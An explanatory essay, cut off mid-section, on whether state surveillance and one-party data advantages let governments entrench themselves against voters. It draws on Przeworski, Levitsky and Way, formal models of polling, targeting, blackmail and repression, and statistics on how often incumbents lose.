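# State surveillance, one-party data advantages and the survival of competitive elections

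## What entrenchment and a data advantage are

In a democracy, elections let voters remove a government. Unlike its challengers, the party in office runs a state that keeps tax returns, health records, police files and often intercepted messages on both voters and those challengers. Governments need much of this information for ordinary work such as collecting taxes and catching criminals. The worry is that a ruling party could use it to stay in office after most voters have turned against it. Judging whether that happens requires careful definitions, because governments also win elections repeatedly for reasons unrelated to surveillance.

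### What elections do

The economist Joseph Schumpeter described democracy as a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. The philosopher Karl Popper valued it because citizens can remove a government without bloodshed. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski defends both ideas and tries to explain why the losers of an election accept the result.

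In his model, a coin toss decides who governs. The winner gets a share *x*, more than half, of whatever there is to divide, and the loser gets 1 − *x*. The incumbent wins the toss with probability *e*, and the two sides toss again when the term ends. A loser who accepts the toss can expect (1 − *x*) + *V*, where *V* is the value of taking part in all the later rounds. A loser who rebels can expect *R*, the likely result of a fight. Peace holds if the loser does better by accepting than by rebelling and a matching condition holds for the winner.

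An incumbent who loads the coin pushes *e* towards 1. The loser can then expect little more than 1 − *x* for ever and has less reason to wait. Przeworski finds that incumbents may still restrain themselves if a rebellion would do both sides enough harm. His model contains no surveillance, but a state that can find the organisers of a revolt before it starts would lower *R*, so the loser may put up with a much more heavily loaded coin. Calm after an election is therefore poor evidence that the election was fair.

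Elections also show everyone how many people oppose the government and on which issues. Dictatorships lack this information and, as Przeworski puts it, "need secret police to find out".

### Telling entrenchment from popularity

Entrenchment is a ruling party's ability to stay in office when voters, choosing freely, would remove it. Long tenure doesn't prove entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs (2015) point out in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that when voters keep re-electing a party because they like it, democracy is working well.

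Three invented countries each have two parties and a government that has just won its third election in a row with 53 per cent of the vote.

Arland's government won 53 per cent of the vote and would have won as much in opposition, because people approve of it. Borland's would have won 49 per cent in opposition, but its ministers are on the news every evening and open new hospitals in the months before a vote, which wins over enough people to add four points. In Corland only 41 per cent want the government to stay, but its strongest rival withdrew after the police threatened to publish private recordings, many opposition organisers stopped organising, and some civil servants voted for the government because they doubted that the ballot was secret.

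The three countries have identical election results, but they differ in how far support can fall before the government loses office. Arland's government must keep half the voters. Borland's survives as long as it would win more than 46 per cent of the vote if it were in opposition. For Corland's, which gains twelve points from pressure and fear, the threshold is 38 per cent.

Borland's government has an incumbency advantage, which means that holding office now makes it more likely to hold office later, whatever the reason. *Social Media and Political Contributions* (2020) gives the usual explanations for this advantage in the United States, which are that incumbents are better candidates, have the staff and fundraising positions that go with office, and get more media attention. Being a better candidate isn't really a gain from office, since a good politician would also do well in opposition,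 so a high re-election rate overstates the advantage. Corland's government has a larger incumbency advantage, but part of it is entrenchment, which works by stopping people from acting on what they want.

Levinson and Sachs would not call Borland's government entrenched in a year when it would have lost had it been in opposition. They take voters' preferences as given, however those preferences came about, and count only what stops a present majority from getting its way. This keeps the concept usable but leaves out how a government may have shaped those preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes "informational autocracies", governments that manage what people know and rely less on repression than older dictatorships did. If Arland's 53 per cent came from voters who had never heard the other side, calling the government popular would be technically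 right but rather misleading. The definition of "choosing freely" has to cover this case. Voters choose freely when they can hear the government's rivals and have no reason to fear the consequences of supporting them. How much of the other side they must hear is a matter of judgement.

Levinson and Sachs also discuss a rival test, under which something is entrenched if it is harder to undo than it was to create. If Corland's rulers first came to power by defeating a party that controlled the same police and had the same advantage, they would not be entrenched under this test, even though 59 per cent of voters want them gone. That is the wrong answer if the question is whether voters can remove a government, but the history still matters because it shows that an opposition party has overcome the advantage before.

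Knowing a government's motive doesn't help much either. Przeworski's *Who Decides What Is Democratic* (2024) describes governments that made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote, plainly hoping to gain from it. The reform helped one government and backfired on another. Extending the vote looks democratic, but Przeworski admits that such measures are hard to classify by intentions or by results.

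### Competitive authoritarianism

If Corland goes on like this, it will fit what political scientists call competitive authoritarianism, a regime that holds real, contested elections on terms that heavily favour the government. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, add that the regime is civilian, that people widely see its democratic institutions as the main route to power, and that incumbents' abuse of the state gives them a significant advantage. Opposition parties campaign openly and sometimes win. In a full dictatorship, nobody has an effective legal way to contest power.

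Levitsky and Way acknowledge that every democracy gives incumbents some advantage. They call the playing field uneven only when incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, the state systematically favours them over the opposition, and all this seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete. They look mainly at money, the media and the law. Their book mentions surveillance as one of the things opposition parties endure, along with harassment and occasional violence, but they explain which regimes survive by a country's ties to the West and the organisational strength of the state and the ruling party. Anyone who credits a regime's survival to its data has to rule out these older explanations. Organisational strength is especially hard to rule out, because a well-organised state also tends to keep good records.

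A government that fits the label isn't necessarily entrenched. Some of these governments had broad public support and could have won a fairer contest, and others lost elections. Scholars also disagree about which countries qualify. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, apply the label to several elected governments, including the US government in 2025, while critics in *American Affairs* argue that the framework does not fit the American case.

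### The information and who holds it

A data advantage is access by one side in an election to useful personal information that the other side lacks. Ordinary opposition research does not count, because anyone can read a rival's old speeches, voting record and court cases. A surveillance-capable state is one that can identify, follow and keep records on large numbers of its citizens, including its political opponents. Such a state gives its ruling party a data advantage only if information from its agencies reaches the party. That may not happen, because tax officials may refuse to hand over a return or a judge may refuse a warrant.

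Four kinds of information are at issue.

| Information | Usual holder | What a challenger can get | Who has it after the government loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative records: tax, health, benefits, addresses | Tax offices, health services, ministries | Whatever the law makes public | The next government |
| Intercepted communications: calls, messages, locations | Intelligence agencies and police | Nothing, lawfully | The next government, if the files survive |
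| Investigators' files: witness statements, bank records, unproved allegations | Police, prosecutors, anti-corruption bodies | What comes out in court | The next government and the courts |
| Campaign databases: voter files, canvassing notes, donor lists | Parties and their contractors | Only a database of its own | The party that built it |

Some intercepted material now comes from spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone or computer and passes on its contents. Spyware can collect messages that encryption protects in transit, along with photographs, contacts and sound from the microphone.

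Election observers already have a term for part of the problem. The *Joint Guidelines for Preventing and Responding to the Misuse of Administrative Resources* define abuse of state resources as an "undue advantage" that parties or candidates obtain through official positions or connections in order to influence an election. The guidelines were written by ODIHR, the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. Observers usually think of state resources as money, buildings and official cars. A ministry's list of patients also fits the definition, and its misuse is harder to detect because copying a list leaves the original in place. The Carter Center's *Summary of Election Obligations and Standards for Data Privacy* (2026) sets a stricter test for personal data in elections,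 under which data collected for one purpose may not be used for another.

Campaign databases differ from the rest because a party can build one lawfully. The core is usually a voter file, a database of registered voters, often with turnout history and other personal details added. According to *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025), a breach at the US Republican Party exposed data on almost 200 million people, including guesses about their religion and their views on abortion. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue from Indian election law that such a file is a barrier to new parties, because spending limits cap what a candidate may spend in one campaign but don't cover a file that an established party has built up over three. That is a fair point about newcomers, but a large opposition party can own a good voter file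 too, so the barrier protects established parties in general and only sometimes favors the government.

### Three channels to the ballot box

**Better campaigning.** A party that knows more about voters can choose more precisely whom to contact and what to tell them. Microtargeting means sending different political messages to different voters based on data about them. State records could improve this targeting, because health ministries record who is waiting for an operation and welfare offices record whose benefits are about to run out.

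Researchers must first show that state data reached the campaign, using access logs, contracts or a whistleblower's copy, and then that it won the party votes. The best design would compare voters the party used the data to target with similar voters randomly left out of the targeting. Researchers must also subtract the votes the party could have gained with a lawful voter file. The data decided the election only if the remaining gain is larger than the winning margin.

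Even a large effect from targeted messages would mostly be incumbency advantage. Voters who change their minds after reading a well-targeted leaflet have still made a choice, and on Levinson and Sachs's approach they count like any other voters. A message that contains a threat is different because it works through fear, as when the ruling party sends a voter a text that mentions their unpaid tax.

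**Pressure on rivals.** Intercepted messages and investigators' files are most useful against a few hundred candidates, donors, journalists, judges and election officials. They can supply compromising material, which is information kept to blackmail, discredit or prosecute a person. Blackmail may get a candidate to withdraw without the public hearing why, a leak damages the candidate publicly, and a prosecution can keep a rival off the ballot. Levitsky, in a radio interview quoted by NPR (2026), described elected authoritarians as turning the state into "both a weapon and a shield". Files serve both purposes, since the same office can pursue an opponent's tax offence and ignore an ally's.

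Levitsky and Way stress that legal repression can be technically correct in each prosecution, with the abuse lying in the choice of targets. Governments can also narrow the field before anyone votes. *How authoritarians win elections without stealing votes* (Amakoh, 2025) found that courts and commissions in several African countries had disqualified opposition candidates. Disqualification depends far more on a compliant court or commission than on secret data, so it isn't in itself evidence of a data advantage.

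Evidence for this channel would include forensic traces of spyware on a rival's phone, and documents showing that a file went from the agency to the party or a friendly newspaper. A comparison with government allies who did the same thing and escaped charges would also help. Suspicious timing is weaker evidence, because genuine cases also come to court in election years. Successful blackmail is the hardest to document because neither side has any reason to talk, so the known cases will lean towards failed attempts and towards governments whose archives were later opened.

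Publishing a true file about a corrupt candidate tells voters something they may want to know, but they get such information about only one side.

**Fear among voters and organisers.** A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful political activity, such as donating, attending meetings or reading certain websites, because they think they are being watched. *Online Political Microtargeting* gives the example of people who hesitate to visit websites about Islam because they expect an extreme right-wing party to win the next election and worry about who will then hold the record of their visits. A rumour of surveillance may be enough to cause this fear, so a government could benefit even if it has no data or its files are disorganised.

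The evidence to look for is a change in people's behaviour after they learn that the state can identify them, compared with similar people who did not learn this or whom the system did not cover. Falling turnout alone could reflect boredom. Organisers and donors should be studied separately from voters, because a secret ballot protects a person's vote but not their other political activity, such as booking a hall for a meeting. Opinion polls become unreliable where the question matters most, because people hide their real political views out of fear, which is known as preference falsification. This also misleads the government doing the surveillance, which may be slow to learn how unpopular it is.

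### What would count as lasting

Levitsky and Way call an authoritarian government stable if the incumbents or their chosen successors stay in power for at least three terms. That is a reasonable threshold for durable entrenchment too, if for much of that time most voters would have removed them given a free choice. If a government survives one bad election with the help of stolen messages, the messages had an effect, but the government is not yet durably entrenched.

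A regime can also outlast its ruling party. Levitsky and Way followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes up to 2008, and 19 of them lasted 15 years or more. But in ten of the 35, the incumbents lost power at least once and their successors used the politicised state they inherited against new opponents. The age of a regime therefore doesn't measure how long a party can hold power.

Some kinds of information keep their value much longer than others. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, a voter file improves with use because each contact with a voter yields data that makes the next contact more effective, though the file also decays as voters move and die. Tax and health records stay current because citizens have to keep supplying the information. An intercepted message about a planned rally is worthless once the rally is over, but a recording of a bribe may give its holder leverage over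 a politician for the politician's whole career.

A ruling party loses most of its data advantage when it is voted out. It keeps its voter file, but control of the tax office, the police and the intelligence service passes to the winner. A ruling party that expects to lose therefore has a reason to copy or destroy state files before leaving office, and a strong reason not to leave if those files document its own offences.

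## What formal models predict

In a formal model, a researcher writes down who the players are, what each wants and what each knows, then works out what they do if everyone responds sensibly to everyone else. The result is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Models are useful because a claim such as "better data keeps a party in office" usually depends on one or two assumptions, and the mathematics makes it easier to see which. They can't show that any real government used its files to win.

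### Private polls

Political scientists usually start from the median voter theorem. It assumes that voters' positions fall on a line from left to right, that each voter chooses the nearer of two candidates, and that both candidates know exactly where the middle voter stands. Both candidates then adopt that voter's position. Neither can have a data advantage, because both already have all the relevant information.

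Real candidates pay for polls and hide the results. Franklin Roosevelt called private polling his "secret weapon", and John F. Kennedy kept his figures in a safe at his brother's house. Both examples come from *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (2008), which Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani wrote after developing a model of their own.

Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2007) set out that model in *Electoral Competition with Privately-Informed Candidates*. Two candidates care only about winning, and each has a private poll that roughly indicates where the median voter stands. They choose platforms at the same time, and the one nearer the median voter wins. If there is an equilibrium in which neither candidate chooses at random, each stands where the median voter would probably be if both polls had given the same result.

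This is because, when the polls agree, both candidates take the same position and each wins half the time. If the median voter was probably a little to the right of that position, either candidate could move slightly to the right and win more often. The only stable position is therefore the one that two matching polls point to, and two matching polls are stronger evidence than one. Suppose the median voter is at −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and each poll is right 70 per cent of the time. If a candidate's poll shows 1, the median voter's expected position based on that poll alone is 0.55. In equilibrium the candidate stands at 0.87, the expected position if both polls show 1.

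This equilibrium often doesn't exist when polls can give many different answers. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2009), in *Private polling in elections and voter welfare*, solve the general case, in which candidates with extreme polls choose their platforms partly at random and move them towards the centre. They also find that voters do better when polls stay private, because the platforms then differ more and one of them is likely to be close to what voters want. More accurate polling helps voters up to a point, then hurts them by making the platforms too similar.

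These results assume that the two candidates have equally good polls, which is not the case when one side has a data advantage. In a variation of the model, one candidate has the 70 per cent poll, the other has none and must announce first, and opinion can drift by up to 2.5 in either direction before the vote. The uninformed candidate can do no better than stand at 0. If the poll result is 1, the informed candidate stands just to the right of 0 and wins about 61 per cent of the time. Averaged over all possible poll results, the informed candidate wins 57 per cent of the time.

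The informed candidate wins by standing slightly closer to what most voters want. This advantage is real but fairly harmless, and it does not entrench the incumbent, because a government that uses its records only to learn what people want can't move far from their preferences.

### Different truths for different voters

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova 2025) gives the informed side more options. A large number of voters choose between a challenger and the status quo. Everybody knows what the status quo offers, which is 0 on a line from −1 to 1. Only the challenger knows what he would deliver, *x*, which could be anywhere on the line. His advertisements must be true, but they can be vague. If *x* is −0.3, he may say it is "somewhere between −0.5 and 0" but not "between 0 and 0.5".

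In her main example, left-wing voters' ideal position is −0.2, right-wing voters' is 0.4, and the challenger needs both groups to win. A voter with ideal position *v* prefers him if 2*v* times the average she expects for his position, *x*, is at least as large as the average she expects for *x*². The average of a square is never negative, so a left-wing voter must expect an *x* below 0 on average and a right-wing voter must expect one above 0. A single public advertisement gives everybody the same expectation, so it cannot win over both groups, and the challenger has no chance of winning.

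With private messages he tells the left that *x* is between −0.4 and 0.2, when that is true, and tells the right that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Each message is just favourable enough to win its audience's votes. Both are true whenever *x* lies between −0.4 and 0.2, which is 30 per cent of the line, so he now wins 30 per cent of the time. That is the best he can do, and the game has other equilibria in which he does worse. More polarisation helps him. If the right's ideal point moves out to 0.5, his best chance rises to about 34 per cent, because voters further from the status quo will accept a vaguer promise of change.

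Publishing every advertisement undoes this. A right-wing voter who also reads the left's message learns that *x* must lie between −0.4 and 0.2. The average of that range is −0.1, on the wrong side of zero for her, so she votes against the challenger. Voters again share one expectation, and the challenger cannot win. The timing of publication matters a good deal. Facebook released 1,433 of the Vote Leave campaign's targeted advertisements to a British parliamentary committee in July 2018, two years after the Brexit referendum they were meant to influence. Publication also works only if voters, or journalists and rivals on their behalf, read what the other side received.

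Titova concludes that better voter data or targeting technology can win elections that are otherwise unwinnable. This result depends on several assumptions. First, only one side targets voters. If both do, voters choose as if they were fully informed, so the advantage depends on the gap between the two sides' data. Second, voters can verify the claims they receive, since empty promises persuade nobody in this model. Third, voters don't consider when their vote would be decisive. A right-wing voter who cares only about the outcome would reason that her vote decides the election only if the left also supports the challenger, consider what the left must have been told, and vote against the challenger. If all voters reason this way, the challenger's chance of winning falls back to zero.

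The informed player in this model is the challenger, so the model is hard to apply to a ruling party, whose record everybody can see. A government could use the same strategy only with things voters can't yet see, such as the cuts it plans to make after the election. The resulting election would be hard to classify, because voters would have heard both sides without being intimidated, yet elected someone they would have rejected if they had shared what they knew with each other.

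### Threats

Unlike polls and advertisements, which act on voters, compromising material acts on candidates and officials. The economics of threatening people are quite different from those of persuading them.

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models an honest, able politician who wants to be re-elected. That desire is enough to produce good policy in all circumstances until a hostile group gains the power to harass the politician. Good policy then follows only in some circumstances, even though no one has taken a bribe. An outside observer might well attribute the bad decisions to incompetence.

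*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) adds bribery. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice that Colombian drug cartels offered judges. In this model, doing the group a favour leaves an official worse off by *c*, because of a bad conscience or the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p*. The official agrees if *b* is at least *c* − *p*, so each unit of threatened punishment reduces the bribe needed by one unit. The group pays the bribe whenever the official agrees, but has to carry out the threat only if the official refuses.

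An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose *c* is 10, four officials in five are able to say yes, and a bribe or punishment of size *z* costs the group *z*²/2 to deliver. With bribes alone, a favour costs the group 50, so it seeks only favours worth more than that. With both tools, the lowest-cost offer combines a threat of 8 with a bribe of 2, and any favour worth more than 10 is worth demanding. If punishment cost a quarter as much to deliver, as it might for someone who already holds a file on the official, the threshold would drop to about 3, and the group would gain from pressuring officials over much smaller favours.

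Threats also change who goes into politics. In the 2006 model, the official is worse off by *p* whether he gives in or not, because the bribe covers only the part of the cost of giving in that exceeds *p*. People with good alternatives therefore stay out of politics. This may be the most valuable effect for a ruling party facing elections, since it weakens the opposition's candidates without ballot tampering. *Plata o Plomo?* gives an example that involves armed threats rather than surveillance files. In June 2002, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignations of 463 mayors. Two months later, 222 of them had resigned and two mayors were dead.

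The model depends on the victim believing two things, that refusal will bring the punishment and that compliance will prevent it. I doubt

 it, a sensible victim might say about compliance, because whoever holds a recording can keep a copy and come back next year. A victim who expects that has much less reason to give in. There is also a risk for the blackmailer. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that an attack through the courts or the press can suggest that the target is honest, since it shows that the target refused. The attack keeps its force only while the public can't tell whether the accusation came from an ordinary source. Leaked files should therefore work best in countries that still have some independent prosecutors and reporters, where a good share of accusations are true, and they should work less well each time a government uses them.

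Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that voters may do well to ignore hostile stories about politicians' private lives. Immunity from prosecution also has a purpose in their model that it lacks when groups can only bribe. If the courts are weak, immunity stops groups from using prosecution as a threat, but it also protects some politicians who deserve to be in court.

### Watching dissidents

In the simplest account, surveillance reduces dissent by frightening people. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models one authority and many individuals, who each choose how much dissent to express based on how strongly they wish to dissent, how bold they are and how likely they think punishment is. If the only effect of surveillance is to make punishment seem more likely, more surveillance means less dissent.

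Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* includes a second effect. The government in the model doesn't know how good or bad things are for its citizens, and it has to decide whether to repress them. Surveillance gives it intelligence on dissidents and some information about the state of the country. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can create a climate of fear.

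But surveillance may also make citizens with access to public information more willing to protest, because protest is more likely to draw the government's attention to an economic or political problem. Surveillance gives them an opportunity to coordinate even if they gain nothing from acting together in itself. Their coordination distorts what the government learns, and on average the government represses less than it otherwise would. The same cameras can therefore suppress protest in one country and have little effect in another, depending on how much repression people expect.

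The hopeful part of this result depends on the government being one that might hold back in response to what it learns. If the police only want names, people have little reason to send them a message. An elected government that fears losing votes over a grievance is more likely to hold back than a dictatorship, though one that is sure of winning may be no more likely to. Researchers have looked for this sort of backlash in the records of the Polish secret police.

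Repression can also weaken a government by leaving its supporters complacent. In a model by Slantchev and Matush, supporters who feel safe have little incentive to defend the regime. If the ruler stops preventive repression and lets an opposition grow, they have a reason to turn out, which can raise the ruler's chance of survival. If the same reasoning extends to elections, which the model does not cover, a party that has scared off every serious rival may find that its voters stay at home.

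### The agency that holds the files

*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models a ruler who relies on a self-interested security agent to stop opponents from organising. The agent can enrich itself through "politics", using its position to take a bigger share of what the ruler gets from power, or through "corruption", making money in ways that don't directly cost the ruler anything.

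Dragu and Przeworski find, surprisingly, that a ruler should prefer an ambitious police chief to a corrupt one. Both are better off when the chief is tempted only by political power, and the ruler is more likely to survive. One possible explanation is that a chief who lives off a share of the ruler's power loses that income when the ruler falls, and so has good reason to look for plots. A chief who also runs a protection racket spends some of that time on the racket instead.

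A large security budget may be a sign of weakness. Dragu and Gieczewski's *Strength in Numbers?* (2024) shows formally that security spending can rise while repressive capacity falls when corruption in the services gets worse. Researchers who measure a state's surveillance capacity by its spending or number of officers could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

Some governments deal with the problem by monitoring their own security staff. In work described by Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026), the sociologist Han Zhang's team studied 51,611 Chinese government procurement contracts. They found cities buying tools such as GPS tracking to monitor frontline security staff as well as the public, and they argue that each kind of monitoring can reduce protest independently of the other.

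Real elections create a further problem for the agency that these models of dictatorship leave out. If the ruling party loses, the agency will work for the other side, and its officers may have to explain what they did. Suppose the ruling party asks an officer for a rival's file. An officer who hands it over will be promoted if the party wins and put on trial if it loses, and the trial is three times as bad as the promotion is good. The officer should therefore hand over the file only if the party has at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. On this reasoning, a party's data advantage is largest when the party needs it least, and it may disappear when the polls turn. A ruling party can delay this by making the officers so complicit that they expect a trial after a defeat whether or not they help, in which case they will work hard to keep it in power.

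### What people hide from the government

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for hiding one's views. Citizens who do this mislead each other as well as the government, and small changes can then have very large effects.

Suppose ten people all want the government gone but differ in how many others must be protesting before they join. One will protest alone. Two will each join once two people are out, the fourth needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person goes out, nobody follows, and the country looks calm. If one of the two people waiting for two protesters needed only one, that person would join the first, then the third would join, then the fourth, and eventually all ten. A poll the day before asking whether people wanted the government gone would have given the same result in both cases.

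The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the same difficulty from the ruler's side in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler pretend to be loyal, so the more a ruler can frighten people, the less he knows about who really supports him. Wintrobe's rulers respond to this dictator's information problem partly by buying loyalty, handing out jobs and favours generously because they can't be sure how much they need to give.

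People who hide their political preferences in public can express them in a secret ballot. Suppose 41 per cent of voters want the government to stay, and a third of the rest tell pollsters that they do too. The government's polls will show 61 per cent support, and it might call an early election because of that figure. Whether it then loses office depends on how many of the people who lied to pollsters also doubt that the ballot is secret.

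People may answer polls dishonestly even without fear. Bernhardt and colleagues' review of polling models describes one in which people know that a policymaker will act on the poll, so they distort their answers to move the policy toward what they want. Everyone may tell the truth in a small poll, but in a large one, where each answer has little effect, some people always have a reason to exaggerate.

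Secret interception can get around this problem while people believe nobody is reading their private messages, because they are more candid there than with pollsters. Once they suspect surveillance, they become careful in private too. A government therefore faces a trade-off between frightening citizens by letting them know they are watched and learning what they honestly think. This affects its general knowledge of public opinion more than its files on particular opponents.

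### From votes gained to terms in office

None of these models says how long a party with a data advantage would last. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Let the government's chance of winning an election be

Φ((*m* + *d*)/*s*)

where *m* is the lead it would have without the data, *d* is what the data adds to that lead, and *s* is how far results typically stray from the expected lead. All three are in percentage points. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance measured in units of *s* into a probability using the bell curve. Because *d* is measured in lead, getting one voter in a hundred to switch sides adds two points, while getting one of the rival's voters in a hundred to stay at home adds about one.

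The table gives the chance of winning one election and of winning five in a row when the parties are level (*m* = 0) and *s* = 5. In the independent column, every election is a fresh draw. In the last two columns, some or all of the luck carries over from one election to the next.

| Gain from data, *d* | One election | Five in a row, independent | Five in a row, half the variance shared | Five in a row, all of it shared |
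|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 point | 58% | 7% | 23% | 58% |
| 3 points | 73% | 20% | 40% | 73% |
| 10 points | 98% | 89% | 92% | 98% |

If election results are independent of one another, a one-point gain helps a party but won't keep it in office for long. With a three-point gain, the party still has a four-in-five chance of losing at least once in five elections. A ten-point gain brings it close to permanent rule. Experiments on campaign persuasion mostly find effects near the low end of this range, so a government that wanted ten points would probably have to get them through pressure and fear.

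The results are sensitive to *s*. Where elections are very predictable, with *s* at 2, a party with a three-point gain wins a single election 93 per cent of the time and five in a row 71 per cent of the time. With *s* at 10, the figures are 62 and 9 per cent. A small data advantage is therefore most dangerous in an evenly divided country where few voters change their minds.

Winning is harder for an entrenched party than for one level with its rival, because an entrenched party has lost the voters' support and *m* is negative. A government that is ten points behind wins about 2 per cent of the time without a data advantage and 8 per cent of the time with a three-point one. A ten-point advantage gives it an even chance of winning one election and a 3 per cent chance of winning five in a row. Corland's government is 18 points behind among voters choosing freely, but pressure and fear move 12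 per cent of the vote, which adds 24 points to its margin and gives it about an 88 per cent chance of winning. To stay entrenched for long, a party needs a gain clearly larger than its deficit at every election.

Real elections are not independent, because a popular leader, a long boom or a weak opposition can last for several terms. In the column with half the variance shared, half of the uncertainty stays the same for all five elections and half is new each time. A party with no data advantage then wins five in a row 17 per cent of the time, more than five times as often as with independent elections. If all the variance is shared, the party that wins the first election wins all five.

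If election results are independent, a party with a three-point gain is about six times as likely as a party without one to win five elections in a row, so a long winning streak looks suspicious. If half the variance is shared across elections, it is only about two and a half times as likely, and many long streaks will belong to parties that were lucky or well liked for a generation. This persistence can also work against a government, because a party that has lost the public's trust may start every later election well behind.

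Changing the rules makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a party starts with a one-point gain from data, and each victory lets it add two more points by redrawing districts, replacing judges or putting an ally in charge of the tax office. Its gain over five elections is 1, 3, 5, 7 and then 9 points. Its chance of winning all five is 31 per cent, compared with 7 per cent without the rule changes, and it would then win the sixth about 99 per cent of the time. Most of the risk lies in the first two elections. A party with no data advantage that gains two points per victory still wins all five 22 per cent of the time. In this example, the rule changes account for most of the increase in the party's chance of winning all five, and the data mainly helps it win the early elections. A rival that won one of those elections could use the same offices to change the rules in its own favour.

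In *Open-Source Information and Repression*, Oechslin (2023) models a government that knows whether it is competent and voters who don't. The opposition can search for evidence of incompetence. The government can secretly block the search, and what it loses by doing so depends on how strong the country's checks on power are. Oechslin examines what happens as phones, satellites and social media make such evidence easier to find.

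In a numerical example of the model, half of all governments are incompetent, and a search finds existing evidence of incompetence half the time. A government that voters know to be incompetent still wins a fifth of the time, while one they know to be competent always wins. If nobody blocks the search, competent governments win 73 per cent of elections and incompetent ones 47 per cent. If blocking is easy, incompetent governments do it, voters learn nothing from the absence of bad news, and both kinds win 60 per cent. More evidence makes blocking more attractive, so incompetent governments end up losing less often where checks are weak, though they lose more often where checks are strong.

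Oechslin also asks which rules a government would choose for itself. A government that must choose before it learns whether it is competent chooses strong checks, because a competent government gains nothing from censorship and is harmed by the suspicion that it censors. This is little reassurance about a party that rewrites the rules in its second or third term, because by then it has had years to learn from its own files whether it is competent.

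## How often governments lose elections

Whether a long run in office is suspicious depends on how often governments usually lose elections. By Przeworski's count, incumbents lost only about 21 per cent of national elections between 1788 and 2008, though defeats became more common towards the end of the twentieth century.

### The first handover is the hardest

Przeworski (2014) reports in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* that in 68 countries, including China and Russia, no party had ever peacefully handed power to another after an election by 2008. Since the Second World War, power has changed hands through 555 elections and 320 coups, according to Przeworski's lecture slides *Democracy* (2024).

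A country takes nine elections on average to reach its first handover of power, then 3.4 to reach the second and 2.3 to reach the third. Przeworski argues that rulers who have never seen a defeated government survive can't know whether losing will put them in opposition or in prison. Many avoid competitive elections, and some lose and refuse to leave. Once one government has left office peacefully and come to no harm, the next has less to fear from losing.

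The table shows the chance that a government wins five elections in a row, calculated from these averages and assuming its chance of losing is the same each time.

| Handover the country is waiting for | Average number of elections it takes | Implied chance of a handover at each election | Chance of five elections without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 11% | 55% |
| Second | 3.4 | 29% | 18% |
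| Third | 2.3 | 43% | 6% |

Five wins in a row are therefore unremarkable in a country where no government has ever handed over power, but rather surprising in a country where two have. The 55 per cent figure is probably too low, because the average leaves out countries that have not yet had a handover. Governments in those countries win so often partly because many of them cheat or frighten people, so a winning streak can be normal for such a country and still be a case of entrenchment.

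In Przeworski's data, incumbents won 92 per cent of elections in which people voted in public and 76 per cent of those with a secret ballot. Public voting gives a government the most direct kind of political surveillance, so the 16-point gap may partly reflect fear. But countries generally adopted the secret ballot later, often along with other reforms, so secrecy can't explain the whole gap.

Handovers also seem to protect the electoral system. *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (Przeworski, 2021) counts 423 spells between 1820 and 2008, periods in which a country held elections under its own rules without a coup, civil war or similar interruption. Of these, 214 broke down before any handover. Among the 156 spells that had a first handover, 26 broke down before a second, and none of the 18 with more than six handovers broke down. Richer countries also have more stable elections,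 but past handovers still help when Przeworski takes income into account.

Przeworski calculates from these patterns that the chance of a constitutional breakdown in the United States in 2020 was about one in a billion. No breakdown happened, but the loser refused to concede and a crowd invaded Congress, which had no precedent in a rich democracy with so many past handovers. He suspects that his model leaves out something that had not mattered before, perhaps political polarisation. Surveillance could be another such factor. Nearly all the elections behind these averages took place before any government could search millions of phone records, so they are a poor guide to elections in a state that can.

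### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Counting defeats doesn't show how much a party gains from holding office and how much from being popular. Regression discontinuity separates the two by comparing parties that barely won with parties that barely lost. If a party wins by 50.1 per cent to 49.9, rain in a few districts might have reversed the result. Across many such elections, the narrow winners and losers should therefore be about equally popular, rich and well led, but only the winners govern. Researchers plot each party's margin of victory or defeat against what happened to it later, then fit one line to the losers and another to the winners. The gap between the lines at a margin of zero is their estimate of the effect of winning.

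Researchers had mostly used the method on local elections or single parliamentary seats. In the US House of Representatives, for example, a party that barely wins a seat is 36 percentage points more likely to win it next time than if it had barely lost. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to control of national government, using 2,709 presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945. A national government can postpone or cancel the next election, which a mayor usually can't, so the researchers check whether the winner is still in power after its term should have ended. In parliamentary elections, being in power means having the most seats.

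Narrow winners are 13 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be in power five years after the election. Six months after the scheduled end of the term, the gap is 10 points. It has disappeared by seven years after the election, or three years after the scheduled end of the term. Neither estimate is very precise. If winning had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as 10 points about 6 or 7 times in 100.

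A ten-point difference in the chance of winning can come from a small expected lead. Between two otherwise evenly matched parties, a difference of that size gives the government a 55 per cent chance and its rival 45 per cent. In the survival arithmetic above, where results typically differ from the expected lead by five points, a lead of about 0.6 points would be enough to produce that difference.

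The average also covers very large differences between regions. The chances below are approximate, calculated from the gaps and percentage changes that Descamps and colleagues report.

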